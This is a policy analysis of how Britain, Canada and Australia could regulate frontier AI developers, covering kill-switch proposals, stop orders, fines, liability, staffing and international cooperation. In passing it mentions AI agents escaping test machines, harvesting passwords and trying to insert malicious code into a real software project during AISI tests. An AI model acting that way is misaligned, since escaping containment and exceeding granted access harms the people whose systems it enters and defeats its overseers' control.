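| Public warning | Evidence of a breach or danger, after giving the company a few days to comment | Regulator | Judicial review, in which a court checks only whether the decision was lawful |
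| Order to fix a fault | A breach is more likely than not | Regulator | A tribunal, with the order in force meanwhile unless the tribunal suspends it |
| Fine | A breach is more likely than not | Senior officials who did not run the investigation | A tribunal, which can reconsider the facts and the amount |
| Personal liability | Beyond reasonable doubt, that a manager agreed to an offence, ignored it or allowed it through neglect | Criminal court | Higher court |
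| Restriction or withdrawal of a model | A serious danger that smaller measures can't contain in time | Regulator or minister for 14 days, then a judge | A hearing within days |

An order is probably the most useful of these, because it changes what the company does. In the example, the regulator could order the developer to disconnect its test machines from the internet within a week. A warning works best when the developer has cautious customers, such as banks that will want an explanation before they renew. A regulator that has warned a company three times about the same fault is relying too much on warnings.

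A fine punishes a breach, so the regulator has to prove one. But it should be able to withdraw a dangerous model without proving a breach, just as a carmaker may have to recall a car with bad brakes even if it followed every rule. The evidence will often be thin when the decision to withdraw is most urgent, so the first order should lapse quickly unless a judge extends it.

Personal liability is hard to apply at foreign companies. The executive who approved the release may live in San Francisco, while the person the police can arrest runs sales in London and has never seen a test report. The law should make each developer name an executive with real authority over releases. If companies start naming junior lawyers instead, the rule isn't working. Local staff should be liable only for what they do themselves, such as destroying documents.

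### The British argument over a kill switch

By early June 2026 Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had tabled an amendment to the cyber bill, backed by 11 other MPs, including two Conservatives. *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) would let ministers order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system running in one.

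A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result could be catastrophic. "Catastrophic" covers large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security and severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister would have to give Parliament the reasons within seven days. Data centres would have to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular drills.

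Shutdown drills are a good idea. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that recent shutdown proposals in California and Congress assume somebody can recognise an imminent catastrophe, but don't establish what evidence would trigger a shutdown or whether anyone has tested the procedure.

Sobel's wording has gaps. It covers AI systems made available to many people in Britain or to essential services, so an agent that escaped from a developer's internal test, as in the Medicare breach, would not trigger the power. Nor would a chatbot that helps a terrorist make a virus, because nobody has compromised a network. The clause lets companies go to the High Court, which could award compensation, but only when ministers step in because a data centre has broken the preparation rules or may be about to. A company that obeyed a shutdown order at once would apparently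 have only ordinary judicial review.

Lord Clement-Jones made a similar proposal in the Lords. He called it a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it could damage critical infrastructure (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*).

On 4 September, Howse reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. But a week later the Cabinet Office rejected the kill switch because Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). A spokesperson argued that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher,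 agreed that switching off access "will do little to protect you" from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

They are right about dangers that start abroad, but Clement-Jones was talking about British infrastructure. If thirty British hospitals were running the same faulty agent, a British order could stop it in all thirty. Each hospital could also switch off its own agent, and in most emergencies its engineers would act long before a minister did. A national power is most useful when some hospitals don't yet know about the fault, or when one refuses to switch off its agent.

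The government also tabled its own amendment that month. Under the "vendor-related directions" in the House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), ministers could forbid an essential service from using a supplier's products, or order it to remove them. They would only have to consider that a risk to national security "could arise" and that the direction was necessary and proportionate. The supplier could be anywhere in the world. The wording is broad enough to cover a foreign developer's model, although it doesn't mention AI.

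This power has a much lower threshold than the one the government rejected, though it applies only to users that ministers have specified in regulations. It also has weaker checks. No judge has to approve a direction, and on security grounds ministers could withhold their reasons, skip consulting the supplier and order the recipient to keep the direction secret. Londono (2026) similarly argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the US government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, and that this endangers free expression. Britain could reduce the risk by having a judge review every secret direction and publishing the number of them each year.

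The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment as the seventh of ten gaps, and recommended closing it. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers went much further and asked the prime minister to support Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, which the government called the wrong approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A ban on development would apply fully to Google DeepMind's London laboratory, but most of that development happens in other countries.

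### What a stop order can do inside one country

A cooperative developer can cut off a country within hours by refusing requests from accounts billed there. If the developer won't cooperate, the government has to work through other companies. Under the Online Safety Act, for example, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers stop dealing with a service, or to make internet providers and app stores block it.

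| Who gets the order | Whom it stops | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | Businesses that rent the model through a British account | Renting it through a foreign subsidiary |
| App stores | New users on phones | The website, or an app they already have |
| Internet providers | Casual users | A virtual private network, which hides the user's location |
| Payment companies | Subscribers with British cards | Free versions and foreign cards |
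| Public bodies | Government departments and public hospitals | Staff using personal accounts |

All of these measures work better on a bank than on a criminal, because a bank has lawyers and auditors who will make sure it obeys, while a hacker can get a foreign account in an afternoon. A stop order is therefore a reasonable response to a model that malfunctions in ordinary use, but it offers little protection against deliberate misuse.

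A regulator can change a developer's behaviour without cutting off all access to its product. In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea at the request of the privacy regulator. Existing users could keep using the app, and the website still worked. DeepSeek changed how it handled personal data, and downloads resumed in late April.

An order can also be narrower than a full withdrawal. If agents built on a model keep finding and using passwords, the regulator could bar those agents from control systems and leave the chatbot on sale. It could ban new sales at once but give hospitals three days to switch to another supplier. The regulator should then check whether people have stopped using the model. If British traffic falls to almost nothing while the developer's Irish traffic jumps, many British users are probably making themselves appear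 to be in Ireland.

No order of this kind affects training abroad. A developer that loses its British customers can keep using the same model to build its next one, and an agent that escapes from its test machines can still break into a British hospital's computers.

### Models that nobody can recall

Stop orders are weakest against open-weight models. A trillion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter takes up about 500 gigabytes, so it fits on a cheap portable drive. Running it takes expensive hardware, but anyone can rent that abroad.

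In January 2025 DeepSeek told the Italian data protection authority that European law didn't apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but the model's weights remained available for download. Even a developer that wants to help can do little about copies that others have downloaded. TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* describes the shutdown requirement in California's vetoed SB 1047, which ended up covering only copies that the developer controlled.

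A government can still stop local cloud companies from hosting a dangerous open-weight model and forbid regulated businesses to use it. That would protect a water company from a faulty model, but not from an attacker who has a copy of it.

It is better to act before publication. The eighth gap the committee identified is the lack of safeguards for irreversible releases. A law could require a developer to offer a model only through its own servers for, say, 90 days before publishing the weights. Testers could use that time to look for dangerous abilities, and the developer could still withdraw the model if they found any. The rule would work on a company that could lose British customers, but a Chinese laboratory that gives its models away and sells nothing in Britain could ignore it. In that case, the government would do best to spend the months before criminals catch up fixing the weaknesses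 they would exploit.

### How large a fine has to be

McLauchlan reported that Canada's proposed Digital Safety Commission could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, but didn't make clear which of the two figures applies or whether the privacy bill or the Safe Social Media Act sets them. An earlier privacy bill, which died in January 2025, had the same two figures and set the maximum at whichever was higher. Solomon's promise of "billions of dollars in fines" makes sense only if the new law also uses the higher figure. Neither of the current bills would let the commission fine a developer just for losing control of an agent during training.

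Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing. At that rate, its annual revenue would be $68 billion. The table applies several laws' maximum fines to a company with that annual revenue.

| Law | Maximum fine | Amount in US dollars | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 30 million won | About $20,000 | 9 seconds |
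| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| Canada, if only the fixed limit applied | C$10 million | About $7 million | 1 hour |
| Canada, if the percentage applied | 3% of global revenue | $2 billion | 11 days |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $2 billion | 11 days |
| UK Online Safety Act | 10% of global revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher | $6.8 billion | 37 days |

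If Canada brings in 3% of the company's sales, and 40% of that is left after the cost of running the models, the company makes about $800 million a year there. A fine of C$10 million would take less than 1% of that. A fine of $2 billion would equal two and a half years of Canadian profit, and the company might leave if it expected another. The maximum is useful for the worst cases, but most fines should be far below it.

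To deter a breach, a fine has to exceed the company's gain divided by the chance of getting caught. If skipping a six-week test earns the developer an extra $50 million in Canada, and the regulator discovers one such breach in four, the fine has to be more than $200 million. The 3% limit would allow a fine well above that, but under the fixed limit the breach would be profitable even if the regulator caught every one.

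If the test would hold up the launch worldwide, the gain from skipping it would be about $1.7 billion at the same rate, and the fine would have to be nearly $7 billion to deter the company. That is over three times the Canadian maximum, and losing the whole Canadian market for a year would cost the company only $800 million. So one mid-sized country probably can't force a developer to delay a launch everywhere. It can make a local delay worth accepting, or run its test alongside the developer's own checks so that the developer gains little by skipping it.

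The maximum fine also depends on which year's revenue is used. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. Four quarters at that level would give a maximum fine of $168 million, about a twelfth as much. Laws often use the last full financial year, which works for a business with steady revenue, such as a supermarket, but gives too small a fine for a fast-growing developer. A frontier law could use the twelve months before the decision instead. It also needs a fixed-sum alternative large enough to matter to a laboratory that has no sales but spends $2 billion a year on research.

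### Getting hold of a foreign company

A country can apply its law to any company that sells to people there, as data protection law already does, but collecting a fine from a foreign company is harder. American courts generally refuse to enforce another government's fines, so Britain's ability to make an American company pay depends on what the company owns in Britain or would lose by leaving the British market.

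Britain's Information Commissioner fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet, £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine the next year because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement agencies, and a higher tribunal reversed most of that ruling only in October 2025. The Dutch regulator fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024, after earlier European fines had failed to change its behaviour, and said it would look into holding the directors personally liable. The message board 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in an American court, likewise refused to pay when Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025 for not answering an information request.

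Regulators have had more success with companies that wanted to stay in their market. OpenAI had no office in Italy in March 2023, when the data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The company switched ChatGPT off there, then added privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. The service was back within a month.

Brazil had a much rougher fight with X. The company closed its Brazilian office in August 2024, after a Supreme Court judge threatened to arrest its representative in a dispute over blocking accounts. The judge ordered X to appoint a new representative, and when it refused, he had internet providers block the site. He also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, another company controlled by Elon Musk, and took money from them towards X's fines. X then appointed a representative and paid, and the site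 returned after 39 days. This was effective, but the judge was enforcing orders about political speech and took money from a separate company, so the case is also an example of what Londono worries about.

Courts are more reluctant to issue orders that apply worldwide. In 2024 Australia's eSafety Commissioner tried to make X hide videos of a church stabbing from users everywhere, after X had blocked them only in Australia. A federal judge refused to extend a temporary worldwide order, and the commissioner dropped the case. A British regulator that ordered a developer to withdraw a model in every country could expect similar trouble.

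OpenAI and Anthropic look much more like companies that want to stay in foreign markets than like Clearview. They have paying customers, including large businesses, in most rich countries. A developer that only publishes model weights may be closer to 4chan.

#### Representatives and local offices

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires a foreign AI company without an office there to appoint a domestic representative if it has annual revenue above 1 trillion won (about $700 million), AI service revenue above 10 billion won, or an average of at least a million Korean users a day. The government can serve papers on the representative and ask it about safety measures, and the company is responsible if the representative breaks the law.

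If a representative costs $100,000 a year, a company that thinks only about money would save about $80,000 a year by breaking the rule, even if it paid the maximum fine of about $20,000 every year. A country that copies the idea should let the regulator block new sales until the company complies. It should also check that the representative can do more than forward questions to California and wait three weeks for each answer.

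Google DeepMind's London headquarters gives Britain more power over the company than a local representative could. Inspectors can visit, interview researchers and copy documents, and a British court can seize property. The weights may be in Google data centres elsewhere, so a visit wouldn't necessarily give the regulator control of a model. Britain also has to avoid putting companies at a disadvantage for having a laboratory there. If duties depend on sales in Britain, DeepMind can't escape them by moving its researchers to California, and a competitor without a London office has the same obligations.

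#### Duties on local users

When a developer ignores everything else, the government can still give orders to the businesses that use its models. It could forbid banks, power companies and hospitals from signing new contracts with a developer that has an unpaid fine or no representative. The government would not need a foreign court's help to do this. For an open-weight model it may be the only option, since the user may be the only company involved that the regulator can find.

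A ban also hurts local businesses when the developer refuses to comply. If the banned model is the best at finding software flaws, the bank loses a good tool, while the developer loses only one customer. Regulators should warn users early and give them time to switch. If regulators keep granting exemptions because nobody can manage without the model, the developer will realize that the ban won't be enforced.

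### Letting victims sue

Under liability law, victims can sue without waiting for a regulator to act. Damages are also easier to collect than fines from a company abroad, because Californian courts will normally enforce a foreign judgment that compensates a victim.

A lawsuit works best when one person suffers serious harm that is clearly linked to a product. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT sued OpenAI in California. The company introduced parental controls the next month, before any court had decided the case.

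The blackout caused by a power company's agent would be much harder to litigate. If each of the 200,000 households lost £50, the total would be £10 million, but hardly anyone would go to court over £50. English negligence law also rarely compensates purely financial losses. In a 1970s case, after a contractor cut a power cable, a steelworks could claim for the metal ruined in its furnace but not for the work it missed while the power was off. Similarly, a restaurant might recover the cost of spoiled food but get nothing for an evening without customers.

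Victims would also have to show what went wrong inside a model they can't examine, with a contractor and a cloud company each blaming somebody else. The Joint Committee on Human Rights said the problems with existing British protections included the difficulty of identifying causes, the lack of effective remedies and uncertain liability. In the US, *liability rules and standards*, from the telecommunications agency NTIA, left such questions for courts, agencies and legislatures to work out over time.

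From 9 December 2026, EU member states must treat software, including AI, as a product, so its maker must pay for injuries and property damage caused by a defect even if the maker was not at fault. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. Britain could copy these rules without creating an AI regulator. The rules do not cover purely financial losses, however, and they exempt free open-source software supplied outside a business, which may protect some publishers of open-weight models.

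In return, developers are likely to ask for a safe harbour, which protects a company from some claims if it met an agreed standard. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary of a panel discussion, includes safe harbours among six possible tools. A safe harbour would make costs more predictable and reward good practice, but the country would need somebody to write the standard, update it and check that companies met it, which is much of the work of a regulator.

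Liability for damage larger than a developer could pay needs to be backed by insurance. Britain already makes operators of nuclear sites pay for damage up to a limit, regardless of fault, and hold insurance for it. A frontier law could require developers to hold perhaps £1 billion of cover before selling in the country. Insurers would then have their own reasons to ask about containment and break-ins. But they have very few past AI disasters to base a price on, and if none of them will sell the cover, ministers will have to choose between keeping the model out of the country and having taxpayers insure it.

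## Building the regulator and sharing work between countries

Britain will need officials who can read a developer's test report and know what to ask next, whatever powers Parliament creates. Few people can do that, and many of them work for the developers. In September, Narayan told Byrne that ministers were still examining how Britain's institutions needed to respond. By early December, ministers had not announced who, if anyone, would regulate frontier developers.

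### Sector regulators, a new body or AISI

The cheapest choice is to leave AI to existing regulators, as Britain has done since 2023. According to *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the previous government said it would legislate only if existing powers and voluntary measures proved inadequate. The Joint Committee on Human Rights has since found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates them, which leaves some victims without redress.

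Sector regulators are good at supervising deployers, because they know what can go wrong in a hospital or a bank, but they are badly placed to supervise developers. If each of the twelve regulators in the cyber bill hired three people who understand how companies train models, Britain would need 36 of them. These experts would often ask the same company the same questions, and most would have no power to make it answer.

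The human rights committee wants a new oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026). That is a much bigger job than supervising frontier developers, and complaints about facial recognition or unfair hiring software could easily take up most of the staff's time. A new body also takes years to set up. Even Ofcom, which already had offices and lawyers when the Online Safety Act passed in October 2023, could not enforce the first main safety duties until March 2025. A small frontier unit inside Ofcom would probably start sooner, but it would need its own budget so that its money wasn't spent on social media work.

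ControlAI, a campaign group, wants national AI safety institutes to become independent regulators that can enforce safety standards. The best argument for this is that it keeps the experts in one organisation. *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work* describes an early proposal for a British national laboratory called Sentinel, based on the assumption that controlling AI would remain a research problem and that regulation would therefore need to be combined unusually closely with research. If AISI became a regulator, testers who found a way past a model's safeguards could order a fix themselves instead of explaining the problem to another agency.

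The Tony Blair Institute's later paper, *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, recommended making AISI an independent technical body but not a regulator. This is compatible with the Sentinel proposal, because Sentinel was meant to be the "brain" of a regulator, and the regulator could still be a separate organisation.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also treats AISI's role as different from a regulator's. It says voluntary cooperation and access to talent have made AISI's work possible, and it wants both protected and strengthened. That is a good reason to give the enforcement powers to another body, because a company will more readily show an unfinished model to a tester that can't fine it.

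Britain's Health and Safety Executive is a regulator with its own scientists, who examine equipment from accidents at a laboratory in Buxton. But its inspectors can seize that equipment, while AISI has to ask developers for access to unreleased models. If Parliament gave AISI or a regulator a legal right of access, developers' goodwill would matter less and the case for keeping AISI separate from the regulator would be weaker.

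A separate regulator would still be better, partly because AISI has made mistakes of its own. During its July tests, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project. A separate regulator could have investigated how AISI let that happen, whereas an AISI with regulatory powers would have had to investigate itself.

The law should then say which findings AISI must pass on to the regulator. It could require AISI to report a severe danger within 24 hours, but let AISI keep early advice on an unfinished model confidential. If the regulator often learns of serious AISI findings from published reports, AISI is sharing too little with it.

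### What the three institutes can afford

| | UK | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced funding | £240 million in 2025, plus £120 million in October 2026 | C$50 million over five years, from 2024 | A$29.9 million in 2025 |
| Rough annual budget | £80 million before the new money | C$10 million (about £5.4 million) | A$7.5 million (about £3.7 million) |
| Typical pay for technical specialists | £65,000 to £145,000 | C$120,000 to C$170,000 | A$130,000 to A$180,000 |

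The British funding figures come from Civil Service World's *Spending Review* and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The annual budgets are estimates based on the £240 million lasting three years and the Australian money lasting four. The Canadian and Australian salaries are approximate rates for senior specialists across each civil service, so the institutes may pay some people more.

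On these assumptions, AISI has about fifteen times the Canadian institute's budget. At a full cost of £150,000 per person, including pension, office and equipment, the Canadian budget would pay for about 36 people and the Australian budget for about 25. Canada can employ fewer than that because C$27 million of its C$50 million goes to outside research through CIFAR, a research organisation.

AISI has grown quickly. It once reported having just over 30 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and by 2025 it had more than 100. But Anthropic advertised research jobs in London that year at around £250,000, before any shares, so AISI can't compete on pay alone. It can offer work that affects national policy and early access to several companies' models.

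### A regulator for six developers

Suppose a British regulator supervises Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and one Chinese company, while AISI tests the models and outside firms do the audits. Suppose also that each developer releases four important models a year. The numbers below are guesses, which readers can replace with their own.

| Work | Assumed amount per year | Staff-weeks |
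|---|---|---|
| Reviewing evidence for new models | 24 models, 6 weeks each | 144 |
| Information notices | 24 notices, 2 weeks each | 48 |
| First reports of incidents | 60 reports, 1 week each | 60 |
| Full investigations | 6 investigations, 30 weeks each | 180 |
| Commissioning and following up audits | 6 audits, 8 weeks each | 48 |
| Checking safety frameworks | 6 companies, 10 weeks each | 60 |
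| Total | | 540 |

After holidays, training and meetings, one person might do 30 weeks of this work a year, so the regulator needs 18 people for it. It also needs about six people to staff an incident desk day and night, eight lawyers, six people to revise the code of practice and work with foreign regulators, and seven managers and support staff, bringing the total to 45.

At £150,000 each, they would cost £6.75 million a year. Another £3 million for secure computers, outside experts and court cases would bring the total to nearly £10 million, or about £1.6 million per developer. Anthropic earns its share in roughly a quarter of an hour, so a fee on developers could easily cover the whole cost.

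The estimate depends most on the number of investigations. If there were 18 a year instead of six, the regulator would need 12 more people. A country that wanted to do all its own testing would need another 19 people, assuming four testers spent six weeks on each of the 24 models, and would also have to pay for computing power. Canada and Australia could probably afford the regulator, but it would be wasteful for each of them to build a second AISI as well.

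### Staff and gifts from the companies

A team of 45 could lose much of its expertise if five people left. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. In her September 2026 letter to Narayan, published by the House of Commons, Chi Onwurah objected to Matt Clifford's global lobbying role at Anthropic. Clifford had advised the prime minister on AI and was staying on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it involving AI. Onwurah asked what would stop him from sharing commercially valuable information and whether some conflicts of interest were too serious to manage by stepping aside from particular decisions.

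A long ban on working for developers would stop some of this, but it would also discourage good researchers from spending a few years at a regulator. Requiring staff to take a six-month paid break before joining a company they supervised seems a fair compromise. Recruits from developers should sell their shares or stay out of decisions about their former employer. These rules are too weak if the regulator's most experienced staff leave just before big decisions about their new employers.

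Governments can become dependent on developers in other ways. According to HM Treasury, Britain is spending £100 million on an AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic are supporting it with up to £200 million in credits for their models. The lab isn't a regulator, and the credits may help it detect an epidemic sooner. But ministers would find it harder to fine a company whose withdrawal could leave a national laboratory short of computing. The government should find out what it would cost to replace the credits before relying on them.

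In 2024 Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that Britain's AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. A Commons committee wanted the government to name the companies that had refused. Naming them would still be good practice. AISI could publish each year how many requests it made to each developer and how many the developer declined, so that the public could see when testing depended on a company's goodwill.

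Regulators may also come to share the companies' views, even without job offers from them. That year a House of Lords committee recommended stronger governance to reduce the risks of "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink", according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*. Hiring some people from hospitals, banks and aviation safety would help.

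### Dividing the work between countries

| Shared work | In place in December 2026 | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting foreign safety reports | Developers already file reports in California and the EU | Acceptance by other countries, once they have duties that the reports could satisfy |
| Joint testing | An international network of institutes, and joint work by AISI and its American counterpart | Wider use of AISI's expertise by other countries |
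| Incident alerts | Warnings between national cyber-security agencies | Prompt reporting by developers under a G20 agreement |
| Common demands | Nothing specific to frontier developers | A G20 compact or a convention |

#### Safety reports

A country could let a developer meet a local duty by sending the report it has already written for Brussels or California, plus a page on any differences in the local version. Medicines regulators do something similar. Since January 2024, Britain's regulator has used assessments by counterparts in the EU, the US, Canada, Australia, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland to approve drugs faster, while keeping the right to refuse them.

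California's public documents are easy for other countries to accept. The confidential reports are more useful, but governments can't always pass them on. The EU AI Act allows the European Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement. Requiring the developer to send both regulators the same report on the same day would be simpler. The receiving country should still be able to ask questions, because the foreign regulator may have accepted a poor report.

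#### Tests

The network of institutes launched in November 2024 with ten members, including Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the US and the EU, but not India. In an early joint exercise, the institutes tested two models in ten languages and found somewhat weaker safeguards outside English. Anyone could download those models, so the exercise didn't settle how countries should share access to an unreleased one. Before a model's release, AISI would probably need the developer's permission, or a legal power, to share its findings with Canada.

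Without an agreement to share results, duplicated testing quickly takes up a lot of staff time. If ten countries each spent 24 staff-weeks on each of the 24 models, they would need 5,760 staff-weeks a year, or about 190 people. If one country tested each model and the other nine each spent a week checking the results, the total would fall to 792 staff-weeks, or about 26 people. Singapore could lead on South-East Asian languages, for instance, and Britain on cyber attacks.

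Repeating some tests is useful because testers make mistakes. A second country could repeat one test in ten, chosen at random. The division of work has failed if developers keep receiving the same questions from several institutes. If nobody finds an error in another country's tests, the repeat tests may not be thorough enough.

#### Incident alerts

Cyber-security agencies already warn each other about attacks, but there seems to be no system dedicated to AI agents that get out of control. A short first alert could list the model, what it did, which systems it might reach next and how to recognise it. Countries would need to agree to send it within 24 hours, even if the developer was still investigating.

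After the Hugging Face break-in in July, an alert about OpenAI's agents might have led Services Australia to search its own records weeks before the company's email arrived. The alert system should also include Japan and Singapore, which the information sharing in Britain's October package leaves out.

#### Common demands

Canada's stated policy is to work with others. Karadeglija (2026), in *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*, quotes Evan Solomon saying the country is "advocating alongside our partners". That makes sense for a small market, but it isn't yet a demand that a developer could accept or refuse. No country will act if each one waits for its partners to act first.

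A developer would gain about $1.7 billion by skipping a six-week test worldwide. That is about twice what it makes in a year in Canada, which accounts for perhaps 3% of its sales, so the threat of losing Canada alone would not deter it. A group of countries that together account for just over 6% of its sales would be worth as much to it in a year as skipping the test.

Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, India and Singapore have a combined GDP of about $17 trillion, roughly four-fifths of the EU's. If they accounted for 15% of the developer's sales, losing those sales for a year would cost it about $4 billion. Together they could therefore probably insist on a test that none of the smaller countries could alone.

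Keeping the group together would be hard. A developer could offer one member early access or a new data centre in return for dropping the demand, and the US government could threaten one member with tariffs. The countries could start with a request that is easy to meet, such as a copy of each safety report on the day the developer sends it to Brussels. They should also agree to publish any separate deal with a developer, so that a member can't quietly weaken the common position.

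A country with weak powers can contribute investigators and evidence to a case in which another country imposes the penalty. For example, the British and Canadian privacy commissioners jointly investigated a data breach at the genetic testing company 23andMe. In June 2025 the British commissioner fined the company £2.31 million, which the Canadian commissioner had no power to do.

### A convention during Britain's G20 presidency

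Alongside its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027. Burnham's Manchester Compact is a separate proposal, and neither has an agreed text. A convention would bind the countries that ratified it, while a G20 compact would normally be a political promise.

The Prime Minister's Office says AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. It also says Burnham is opening AISI's expertise to other countries, which could help governments that have no testers of their own. But AISI's staff can't test every country's models and advise every government while serving a new British regulator, even with the extra £120 million.

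The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the prime minister wants agreement during the presidency but accepts that the world can't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. Agreement will be difficult because the G20 works by consensus and includes both the US and China. Britain and the US also refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration in February 2025, though it demanded much less than a binding convention would.

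Governments are more likely to agree on a narrow convention than a broad one. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, they took only five months to adopt a convention that requires countries to warn each other of nuclear accidents with effects across borders. An AI version could require a government to pass a developer's report on to another country when an AI agent enters computers there. Governments could agree to this without first settling how much risk is acceptable.

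A treaty that prescribed particular safeguards could become outdated before it took effect. In the letter that Burnham quoted, AISI warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The treaty should therefore contain the duties to report and cooperate, and leave test methods to standards that the institutes can revise.

### When a foreign regulator changes course

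Relying on another country's rules saves money, but that country can change them. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to report large training runs and their safety test results to the US government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A country that had relied on those reports would have had no domestic law requiring developers to provide them.

A smaller country can protect itself by putting the reporting duty in its own statute and accepting a foreign report as one way to comply. If California repealed its law, developers would have to send the same information directly to the smaller country's regulator. The regulator should also compare each new foreign report with the previous year's. If a section on internal use shrinks from twenty pages to two, the regulator can ask the developer for the missing information without waiting for the foreign law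 to change.

Canada and Australia would still need a few testers of their own, even if AISI did most of the work. The White House request that delayed AISI's access to new models in September could also have cut off every country relying on AISI's results. Five or six good testers couldn't replace AISI, but they could examine the model behind a local emergency and judge whether a reassuring foreign report was credible.
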